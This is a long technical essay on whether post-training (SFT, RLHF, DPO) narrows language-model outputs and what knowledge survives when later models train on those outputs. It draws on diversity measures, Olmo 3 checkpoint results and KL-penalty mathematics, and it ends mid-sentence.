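# Does training a language model for approval narrow its outputs, and what knowledge do those outputs pass to later models?

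## The question, the argument and the basic terms

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then write it. A developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web, then trains it further to give answers that people, or automated judges standing in for them, approve of. Many of those answers later become training data for other models, sometimes by design and sometimes because another developer collects web pages that contain them. What a later model can learn from these answers depends on whether they contain everything the first model knew or only what it typically said.

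There is a short argument that much of what a language model knows is lost when later models learn from its outputs. The argument depends on how a model picks its words and on what it means for a model to know something it does not say.

### How a model turns probabilities into text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the answer, so a model defines a distribution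 over whole answers as well as over single tokens.

Sampling means picking each token at random in proportion to its probability. If the program always picks the most likely token instead, the same prompt always gives the same text, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as generic and often repetitive. Sampling eventually produces strange sentences, because the tail of the distribution contains so many odd words that one of them will get picked, even though each is improbable.

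Temperature is the usual compromise. The model computes a raw score for each token, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the program first divides the scores by a temperature τ below 1, the likely words gain at the expense of the unlikely ones. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. These are the textbook's four words at four settings:

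| Next word | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The words keep the same order at every temperature, and no word's probability reaches zero (the zeros in the table come from rounding). But at lower temperatures, it takes more samples to see the rare words. Twenty draws have about an 81% chance of including "that" at least once at temperature 1, and about a one in three chance at 0.5. Because a training set contains a finite number of samples, this difference strongly affects which words appear in a later model's training data.

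### What each stage of training does

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of text. The error at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The result is a base model, which continues text well but is not much use as an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, quote an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It replied, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," which is a plausible next line in a list of requests.

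Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, so it learns to produce similar responses. People wrote many of the early examples. Stronger models now supply most examples, according to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

A reward model is a separate model that predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer. The raters may be paid annotators, users voting on a website, or another language model. The reward model learns from their choices to give every answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)), where z₁ and z₂ are the two scores. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when answer 1 leads by one point, and about 95% when it leads by three.

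Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that score to train the language model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the language model against it. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. The program usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from where it started, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

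Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. The same β controls how far the model may move from that starting model.

Approval optimisation is a convenient name for training that raises the probability of answers that people, a reward model or an AI judge prefer, as RLHF and DPO both do. Post-training is a wider term that covers everything after pretraining, including SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a sum with a known result.

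### Three routes from output to training data

Developers generate some training text on purpose. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of how to do this at scale, attributes the practice to a "data wall", meaning that dense, well-written human text becomes hard to find beyond a few trillion tokens. Developers often have a model rephrase existing web pages, for instance as questions and answers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for one family of openly available models, including about 6.5 trillion from rephrased web documents. The model that does the rephrasing may have been through post-training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which compared about 600 fairly small models trained on different mixtures of natural and synthetic text, an instruction-tuned Mistral model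 wrote all the synthetic text. Habits that one model picked up in post-training can therefore reach another model in pretraining, along with facts from the source pages.

Outputs reach later models more directly when a developer collects a strong model's answers to a set of prompts and trains another model on them, usually in the SFT stage. The first model is the teacher and the second is the student. Lambert describes how public datasets for this purpose grew from Alpaca in 2023, with 52,000 prompts and roughly 10 million tokens, to OpenThoughts 3 in 2025, with around 10 billion tokens. People loosely call this practice distillation. In the strict sense, distillation trains the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities at each token, including the 0.08 for "that" even if the teacher never wrote it. Training on the teacher's written answers uses only the words that happened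 to be sampled.

Model-written text can also reach later models through the web, without anyone intending it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from public web crawls and corrected for errors made by AI-detection software. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a model had written or edited, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before. It is lowest on the best-connected sites, at 11.6%, and highest on the least connected, at 27.5%. These are shares of pages rather than words, and developers filter a crawl before they train on it, so the proportion in a training set could be quite different.

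### What counts as knowledge

"Knowledge" here covers facts, skills, and the range of styles and viewpoints that would be acceptable in an answer. The definition is broad because much of what might be lost is not factual. An answer is valid if a competent judge would accept it, and many prompts have more than one valid answer.

*Inside-Out* (2025) measured a case in which models hold facts that they do not output. It drew 1,000 answers from models for each of a set of factual questions. For 9% of the questions, a scoring method that uses the model's internal states ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although none of the 1,000 answers was correct.

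Skills are harder to count, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a model gives the standard textbook proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. It may also be capable of a geometric proof but almost never produce it when a user simply asks for "a proof". The geometric proof is then outside the model's default behaviour, which is what the model produces when the prompt does not ask for a particular view, style or alternative.

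A model can also express fewer viewpoints than it is able to. A model trained on a lot of political writing can presumably argue for many positions, including unpopular ones, but Casper and colleagues cite a finding that models expressed a narrow distribution of political views after RLHF. The same could be true of style, if a model that can write a blunt or funny condolence letter nearly always writes a gentle one.

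### Mode collapse, model collapse, forgetting and refusal

Suppose someone asks a base model a hundred times for a good novel about the sea and gets forty different titles. After the model is optimised for approval, it answers *Moby-Dick* ninety times out of a hundred. This is called mode collapse, where a mode is the peak of a distribution. Casper and colleagues use the term when a model's samples become less diverse after reinforcement learning, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes post-trained models as more uniform in their outputs than their base models. "Narrowing" is a plainer word for mode collapse. It describes only the outputs, and the other thirty-nine titles may still be in the model's weights.

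Model collapse, as distinct from mode collapse, occurs across a succession of models and does not require approval optimisation. A second model learns from the first one's answers, a third from the second's, and the rarer titles become less common at each step until the latest model no longer produces them. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) describes this as a progressive loss of the tails of the original distribution, and Lambert adds that small mistakes can grow from one round to the next.

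In catastrophic forgetting, new training overwrites what earlier training stored in the same model. The titles are gone from the weights, so no prompt will recover them. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model optimised for reward alone would typically forget what it learned in pretraining, and they give this as the reason for the KL penalty.

A question about sea novels would rarely lead to a refusal. The textbook's example is a question about how to embezzle money, for which the preferred answer is a refusal with a reminder that embezzling is a felony. The model may know how people embezzle, but the developer has trained it to withhold that information. Jurafsky and Martin report work in which adding only 500 safety examples to a large instruction dataset substantially reduced harmful answers.

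Asking directly for the missing item partly distinguishes narrowing, forgetting and refusal. A narrowed model will often supply a lesser-known novel on request, while a model that has forgotten the book cannot, and a refusal is usually explicit. The *Inside-Out* result is a reason for caution, because its questions asked for the fact and the samples still lacked it.

### The argument

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

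1. Approval optimisation narrows what a model emits.
2. What disappears from the outputs includes valid knowledge that the model still holds.
3. A student learns only what the samples contain.
4. Nothing else in the student's training supplies the rest.

Therefore, knowledge disappears between one generation of models and the next.

Researchers already make similar claims. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* argues that if a teacher model's outputs lack diversity, the outputs of student models trained on them will be even less diverse.

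The conclusion depends on all four premises. If only errors disappear in step 2, the student is better off without them, and if the teacher has forgotten something, its outputs are not the reason the student fails to learn it. "Disappears" must also have the same meaning throughout the argument. It must mean that an answer is absent from the training set, or too rare there for the student to learn. An answer that falls from 8% of samples to 2% will still appear about 20,000 times in a million samples, so it has not necessarily disappeared in this sense. In premise 4, "nothing else" excludes human-written text, other teachers, and any tool or checker that could lead the student to the missing answer.

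Premise 4 also depends on whether the teacher's own training data is still available. A developer who has that data can train the student on it directly, so the student can learn what the teacher's outputs left out. Often nobody has it. The essayist Gwern, who argues in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that old outputs are worth training on, points out that much training data is proprietary, and that expiring licences and privacy law can leave a company without access even to its own data. Gwern reports that OpenAI has said it deleted the datasets behind GPT-3, its 2020 model, to avoid lawsuits over books, so a successor may lack GPT-3's knowledge of some books. Other data cannot be collected again. No one in 2025 could hire raters to judge answers as people would have judged them in 2020, and a private document that a user gave a model may survive only in the text the model wrote from it.

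## How narrowing is measured, and how much has been found

Premise 1 is about variety, so testing it requires a measure of variety. Researchers use several, and these can give very different results for the same set of answers.

Suppose a user asks a model sixteen times for a good novel about the sea, and every reply recommends *Moby-Dick* in different words. One reply calls it "a towering classic of the ocean" and another "the greatest whaling story in English". Although the sixteen texts differ, a later model could learn about only one book from them.

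### What each measure counts

The simplest method counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in a model's answers. Longer answers contain more of them by chance, so *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* divides the count by the number expected from random draws from the vocabulary. This method catches stock phrases well, but it counts every rewording as new material.

Embedding distance comes closer to measuring differences in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Averaging one minus the cosine over all pairs of answers gives a diversity score for the set. But embeddings also reflect topic, vocabulary and format,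 so "Try *Moby-Dick*, a classic of the sea" and "Try *Lord Jim*, a classic of the sea" would probably get similar embeddings even though they recommend different books.

Researchers can also check whether answers contradict each other. A classifier estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The score is 0 when all the answers imply each other, 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when they contradict each other more than they agree. This should detect when a model argues both for and against a policy in similar words. However, these classifiers are trained on single sentences, so the method compares sentences that hold the same position in each answer, which works poorly when two answers make the same points in a different order. A high score is also ambiguous, because the answers may express several defensible views or the model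 may be confused.

The effective number of outputs is the easiest measure to interpret. It is e^H, where H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, and p is the share of answers that give each title. Forty equally common titles have an effective number of 40. If 90 answers out of 100 are *Moby-Dick* and ten other titles appear once each, the effective number is about 1.7, although eleven titles appear. Before calculating it, somebody must decide which answers count as the same.

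*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) replaces that decision with a table of similarities between every pair of answers. The method divides each entry by the number of answers, computes the table's eigenvalues (numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the answers spread over independent directions), and uses them in the entropy formula in place of the shares. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated answers therefore count as 2, two identical ones as 1, and two with a similarity of 0.8 as about 1.4. The user chooses the similarity function, so a Vendi score that uses embeddings has the same weaknesses as embedding distance.

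This is roughly how the measures would score the sixteen *Moby-Dick* replies, assuming that every pair has an embedding similarity of 0.95:

| Measure | Possible range | Sixteen rewordings of one recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0 to 1 | High |
| Embedding distance | About 0 to 1 | 0.05 |
| Logical contradiction | 0 to 2 | Near 0, if the classifier works well |
| Effective number, counting titles | 1 to 16 | 1 |
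| Vendi score from embeddings | 1 to 16 | About 1.4 |

Measures also differ in how much weight they give to rare answers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of measures with an adjustable "order". Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, and the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. The same choice exists for simple counts. For the 90 *Moby-Dick* answers and the ten titles that appear once each, counting every title equally gives 11. The entropy version gives 1.7, a version based on the chance that two random answers match gives 1.2, and a version based only on the most common answer gives 1.1. The studies below mostly use entropy or matching, so their results depend heavily on how dominant the most common answer is and fairly little on whether rare answers survive, which may be what matters for a later model.

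### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Researchers can apply all of these measures to repeated answers to one prompt or to answers to many different prompts, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A model might write the same story every time it gets a particular prompt, but a different story for each prompt. Another might vary its plots each time but name the heroine Elara in half of its stories.

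The name Elara is a real example of narrowing. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages and recorded the characters' names. When they did nothing to prevent repetition, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate that fourteen equally common names would produce. A heroine called Elara doesn't look odd in a single story, so this kind of narrowing is noticeable only when stories are compared.

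Which kind of variety matters more depends on how a developer builds a training set. A developer who collects one answer to each of a million prompts relies on the prompts to bring out different material, because variety within a prompt affects only which answer happens to be drawn. If the developer instead collects sixteen solutions to each mathematics problem, the solutions need to differ.

### Early observations, and a correction

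*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022), an essay with a mistaken title, helped spread the term "mode collapse" among people who study language models. It compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", davinci gave widely varied replies, while text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer to this question. text-davinci-002 often gave its chosen token a probability above 99%.

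When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The instruction-following model put far more probability on 97 than on any other number. Rewording the request often changed the top number, but that number still got about 10% to 70% of the probability. The model's answers were biased even when the prompt described the roll of a fair die.

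Janus also edited the model's answers partway through and let it continue. After a changed phrase or even a strange new claim about bugs, the text usually diverged for about a sentence and then returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word. Janus called such endings attractors and found none in the base model. A low temperature alone would not explain why the text returned to the same ending after an edit.

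Janus originally blamed RLHF in the essay's title, but later added a correction saying that several credible sources had indicated text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF. OpenAI had said only that the model used the same human feedback data and a "similar but slightly different" method. So the most widely discussed example of RLHF narrowing a model came from a model trained another way, and dozens of people who had discussed it with Janus had not noticed.

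The essay's one anecdote about actual reinforcement learning, which Janus heard from the researcher Paul Christiano, describes an extreme case of narrowing across prompts. OpenAI had accidentally overtrained a model on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt was. If a story offered no easy route to a wedding, the model could end it and start another.

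A year later, Robert Kirk and colleagues made a proper comparison of model outputs after SFT and after RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that, on summarisation, they found RLHF reduced variety both within and across prompts, on several measures of wording and meaning. On general instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference. These results support premise 1 for summarisation but not for instruction following, which is closer to what people use chatbots for.

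Comparing SFT with RLHF also leaves out the change from the base model to SFT. If SFT has already removed most of the base model's variety, the comparison does not measure that loss.

### Stage by stage through Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* starts from the base model of Olmo 3, a family of openly released models whose developers published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each training stage. It covers 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, in three lines that share this base model.

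The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples from the teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The next stage was DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

Models in the Instruct line answer directly. They go through the same three training stages with different data, and their 2.2 million SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.

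The developers trained RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. They made six versions, which differ in their rewards or length of training.

Each model wrote sixteen answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The fifteen tasks included news summaries, school mathematics, programming, short stories and questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks had about 500 prompts. The study removed the Think models' written reasoning before scoring, so the results describe only final answers. It measured variety among the answers to each prompt and then averaged across prompts, so it cannot detect an Elara problem.

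This table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the fifteen tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two full lines, Think and Instruct, end up almost equally narrow. Nearly all of Think's narrowing happens at SFT, where it learns to reproduce the two teachers' answers. Instruct narrows less at SFT and then a good deal more at DPO.

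The Vendi score expresses the same result more intuitively, as an effective number of different outputs. Out of sixteen answers, the base model produces about 3.4 effective outputs and the finished models about 1.8. For short stories, the number falls from 6.9 to 2.6. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it falls from 2.1 to 1.3 in the Think line, so sixteen solutions contain little more than one distinct solution. These figures come from the same embeddings as the percentages in the table, so they are not independent evidence of narrowing.

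Word-level variety, by contrast, rises on average. Across the fifteen tasks, the mean score for distinct word sequences goes from 0.42 in the base model to 0.58 in the finished Think model. The increase is largest on open-ended tasks. On short stories, the score rises from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance falls from 0.54 to 0.20, the same pattern as in the *Moby-Dick* case but on a large scale. Some of that rise may be due only to the base model repeating itself within a story, which would lower its score. On GSM8K and several other mathematics and programming tasks, word-level variety falls as well.

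Logical variety falls much less. The contradiction score, averaged over the twelve non-programming tasks, falls from 1.03 in the base model to 0.93 in Think and 0.86 in Instruct. On PRISM, the set of prompts about contested values, Think stays slightly above 1, so its answers still contradict each other more than they agree, even though their embeddings have converged. The study could not establish whether these contradictions reflect a real range of positions or incoherence.

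This measure is too insensitive to rely on heavily. It gives Think's sixteen nearly identical GSM8K solutions a score of 0.70, when a sensitive measure would put them near 0. Still, its results are a reason not to read "62% of diversity lost" as "62% of the different claims lost". The percentage describes distances between embeddings, and nobody has shown that those distances shrink in proportion to the number of distinct facts or opinions.

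### How much of the loss to blame on each stage

The table invites a simple conclusion, that SFT does most of the damage. There are several reasons for caution.

Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, and that checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. Training on the broader Instruct data then restored a median of 40% of the loss. The −38 in the table therefore combines a large loss with a partial recovery. A base model trained only on the Instruct data might have kept more or less than the 62% of variety that remained after Instruct's SFT, but no checkpoint exists to test this. If it had kept more, DPO might have had more to remove and would look worse.

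The order of the stages also makes DPO's effect look small in the Think line. DPO removed 4 of Think's remaining 38 points (about 11%) and 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 (about 37%). According to the study, the difference arises because Think's answers were already narrow. If the preferred and rejected answers are both typical of what the model already says, DPO has little difference to act on. Measuring the effect of DPO on its own would require applying it to a model that had not been through SFT, and the Olmo 3 lines do not include one.

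The loss of variety also differs widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the Instruct line, DPO removes more variety than SFT on six of the fifteen tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, SFT removes 8% of the base model's variety and DPO removes 48%. SFT accounts for most of the loss on stories, PRISM and everyday requests from chatbot users, which are the open-ended tasks where a wide range of answers is most obviously valuable.

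Temperature is a smaller worry. The study used 0.6 for every model to keep the comparison fair, although the recommended setting for Olmo 3's base model is 1.0. The lower setting reduces the base model's embedding distance by 11%, much less than the 62% loss. The study did not repeat this check on the finished models, so it is unknown how much more varied their outputs would be at 1.0.

Format could also matter, since a model that reasons first might settle on one answer before it starts writing. To test this, the study ran the Think models with an empty reasoning section. It concluded that variety did not come back, which is true on most tasks, but its own results show a clear increase on the three summarisation tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance doubles from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also get much worse, with a judge preferring them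 to human-written ones only 12.5% of the time, down from 38%, so some of the extra variety is probably bad summaries. The next premise depends on a separate question, which is how much of the lost variety consisted of errors in the first place.

Finally, RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it looks that reinforcement learning on its own preserves variety. The models kept nearly all their variety, but most of them also stayed about as capable as they were, and a model that has changed little will have lost little variety. On GSM8K, the six versions get between 50% and 61% of answers right at the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Several of the versions also trained on rewards that a program could verify, such as whether code passes its tests, so their results are little guide to what reinforcement learning does when the reward is a rater's approval.

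### Imitation and approval

Even with those caveats, the Olmo 3 results count against premise 1 as it stands. The premise attributes narrowing to approval optimisation, but the largest single loss of diversity in the study happened in SFT, where the model only learns to reproduce other models' answers.

Independent evidence indicates that stock outputs can come from imitation. Many models write stories about a man named Elias and a lighthouse. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Imitation of those stories is enough to explain the pattern without a theory of human preferences.

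Other studies do point to preference training. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite work by Liu, who found that SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions, all the answers given after alignment fell into a single cluster of meaning. The Instruct line behaves much the same way on that task, so the findings may be compatible. A model with SFT data from many sources could easily lose most of its variety at DPO, while a model that copied two teachers would have lost it before that stage.

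Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. They divide the model's chance by that of a target population, usually people. If people split evenly between two survey answers, two of their answers match half the time. If a model splits 80 to 20, two of its answers match 68% of the time, so the ratio is 1.36. The model is too narrow if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

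The paper shows mathematically that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow or broaden outputs. The average ratio of the model's chance of a match to the target's equals 1 plus three terms. The random differences between models trained on different small samples and the squared size of the average error can only raise the ratio. The third term depends on where the error falls, and is negative if the model puts too little probability on the target's most common answers. It can outweigh the other two. The paper also proves that the model's chance of a match can differ from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. A model that learns its target well enough must therefore end up about as varied as the target.

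Their experiments fit this. Before fine-tuning, three of four small instruction-trained models were too narrow compared with real answers to three large surveys, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, some models started narrower than human-written solutions and others broader, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. At 0.74, a model offers about a third more effective choices than people do. Fine-tuning on the human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions. All four models had between 2 and 4 billion parameters, so the largest models may behave differently, and the programming result covers only code that the analysis software could parse. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training always narrows a model's outputs.

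Together with the Olmo 3 findings, these results suggest that SFT moves a model toward the variety of its examples. A model trained on answers from two similar teacher models becomes narrow, while one trained on a large sample of human answers ends up with roughly human variety. This also explains how Instruct could recover some variety during the same stage that destroyed it in the Think line.

Approval could still have had an indirect effect, because QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT models had been through their own post-training before they wrote examples for Olmo 3. If approval optimisation had narrowed any of these teachers, Olmo 3 would have learned that narrowness by imitation, and the loss would appear in the table under SFT. The study cannot separate narrowness caused by approval optimisation from narrowness the teachers had for other reasons.

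So premise 1 needs rewording. Post-training usually narrows the range of a model's answers to a given prompt, sometimes by more than half on embedding measures. Preference training causes part of this directly, and imitation of other models causes much of the rest. If a developer skipped RLHF and DPO but trained on a popular assistant's answers, the model's answers would still narrow.

The new wording makes the first step of the argument overlap with the third, because Think's SFT stage already trains one model on samples from others. That training made its answers much more alike.

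### Similar answers from different models

A developer could restore variety by collecting outputs from several models if each model narrowed toward a different set of answers. The more their answers overlap, the less this would help.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions taken from real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered each question 50 times at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models.

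Some of the overlaps were word for word. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a self-help page, gave the same nine-word answer. The authors do not know why models from different companies are so similar, but suggest shared data sources and training on each other's outputs as possible causes.

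Their best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". Their two-dimensional plot of answers from 25 models shows a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalysed this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and disputed much of it. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers and a weaver in 13.6%. Pickpockets, glaciers, candles and more than thirty other comparisons also appeared. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried.

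The effective number of comparisons in the 750 answers was 6.2, but 132 of those answers offered the user several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 that used only one, the effective number was 1.9, and 85% included a river. Training a student model on the full set would expose it to the pickpocket and the glacier, but mostly as items in a list, and mostly from five of the fifteen models.

Their more general objection is to the 0.8 threshold. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question with random pairs of answers to different questions, which have similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two answers to the same question will be more similar than that, because they share a subject and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to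 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. As with *Lord Jim* earlier, a high similarity does not show that two answers have the same content.

Even after this correction, answers to the same question in the original data exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs do, so the models probably converge, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Neither group collected answers from people, so it is unclear how much more varied a comparable set of human answers would be. The evidence is discouraging but far from decisive for a developer hoping to restore lost variety by adding a second teacher, because the models use the same metaphor most often but differ in how often they use the others.

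## Why optimising for approval concentrates outputs

DPO made answers less varied in both of the Olmo 3 lines that used it. Some loss of variety follows from the objective that RLHF and DPO share. The size of the loss depends on the strength of the KL penalty and on what raters like.

### The distribution that training aims for

RLHF and DPO both look for the model with the highest average reward minus a penalty, β × KL. Without the penalty, a model could maximise its reward by giving the single highest-scoring answer every time. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that this remains true when several answers tie for first place, because a model loses no reward by giving only one of them.

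With the penalty, the optimum is a spread of answers, and it has an exact formula. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. Training maximises

Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)].

Now define a target distribution

p\*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranged, this gives R(y) = β log p\*(y) − β log p₀(y) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective cancels the p₀ terms, as an appendix to *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) shows, and leaves

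β log Z − β × KL(p‖p\*).

Training cannot change Z. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible model gives every answer exactly its target probability. The starting model, p₀, usually comes from SFT, so it already lacks any variety lost at that stage.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

p\*(a) / p\*(b) = p₀(a) / p₀(b) × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β).

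Most of what we can learn about narrowing from theory comes from this ratio. In the usual reward model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that raters would prefer the better answer 52.5% of the time, so they are close to indifferent. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, the better one ends up 2.7 times as common at β = 0.1, about 22,000 times as common at β = 0.01, and more than 10⁴³ times as common at β = 0.001. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a commonly used setting.

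If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the starting model. Suppose the starting model recommends *Moby-Dick* ten times as often as *Lord Jim* and raters like both answers equally. The optimal model also recommends *Moby-Dick* ten times as often for any value of β, so weakening the penalty does not change the ratio.

The exponential is also never zero, so any answer the starting model could give remains possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty "prevents mode collapse", which is true in the strict sense that the model never settles on one answer with certainty. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will not appear in any training set. GX-Chen and colleagues use a more practical standard, counting a model as diverse if all its high-reward answers have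 high probability.

When a rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines whether the trained model favours it. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which the starting model assigns about 1.7% to an answer with a reward of 0.75 and about 0.3% to one with a reward of 1. The two become equally likely at β = 0.132, and below that value the better answer is more likely. At β = 0.1 it is still less than twice as likely as the other, but at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. A student's training data would therefore contain plenty of both answers only within a fairly small range of β.

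### The direction of the penalty

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The standard penalty averages over the trained model's own answers, called the reverse direction, so an answer that the model has stopped giving contributes nothing. The forward direction averages over the other distribution's answers, and the divergence grows without limit if the model drops any of them. SFT minimises a forward KL divergence from its examples, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows, so it heavily penalises a model for ignoring a kind of answer that the examples contain.

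Many researchers therefore blame reverse KL for narrowing. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, for instance, blames reverse KL's "mode-seeking" behaviour for the loss of variety under GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers within a group. The usual illustration of mode-seeking fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both.

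GX-Chen and colleagues repeated this illustration with a model that could set the probability of each value separately. The model reproduced both humps with either direction of the divergence. A large language model is much closer to this flexible model than to a bell curve, so on their account the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the divergence.

They also found that if a developer uses a forward KL penalty instead, the optimum becomes β p₀(y) / (Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same formula separately. Equally rewarded answers still keep their starting ratio, and a small β still produces a narrow target.

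But the forward target is less narrow than the reverse one. For two equally common answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β = 0.001, the forward formula gives the lower-reward answer a probability of about 0.5%. A million samples would contain it some 5,000 times, whereas under the reverse formula they would almost certainly not contain it at all. So GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a forward penalty doesn't guarantee diversity, but the direction of the penalty still matters for preserving rare answers. Lanchantin and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result, in which Wang and colleagues trained models with several versions of DPO. Reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the least diversity, while forward KL gave the most diversity and lower accuracy.

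### Is the objective narrow by design?

The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is stronger than its argument, which covers two situations. In one, rewards vary and the penalty is weak, and the target then concentrates on the highest-scoring answers for the reasons above. That part is simple mathematics and I see no way around it -- 

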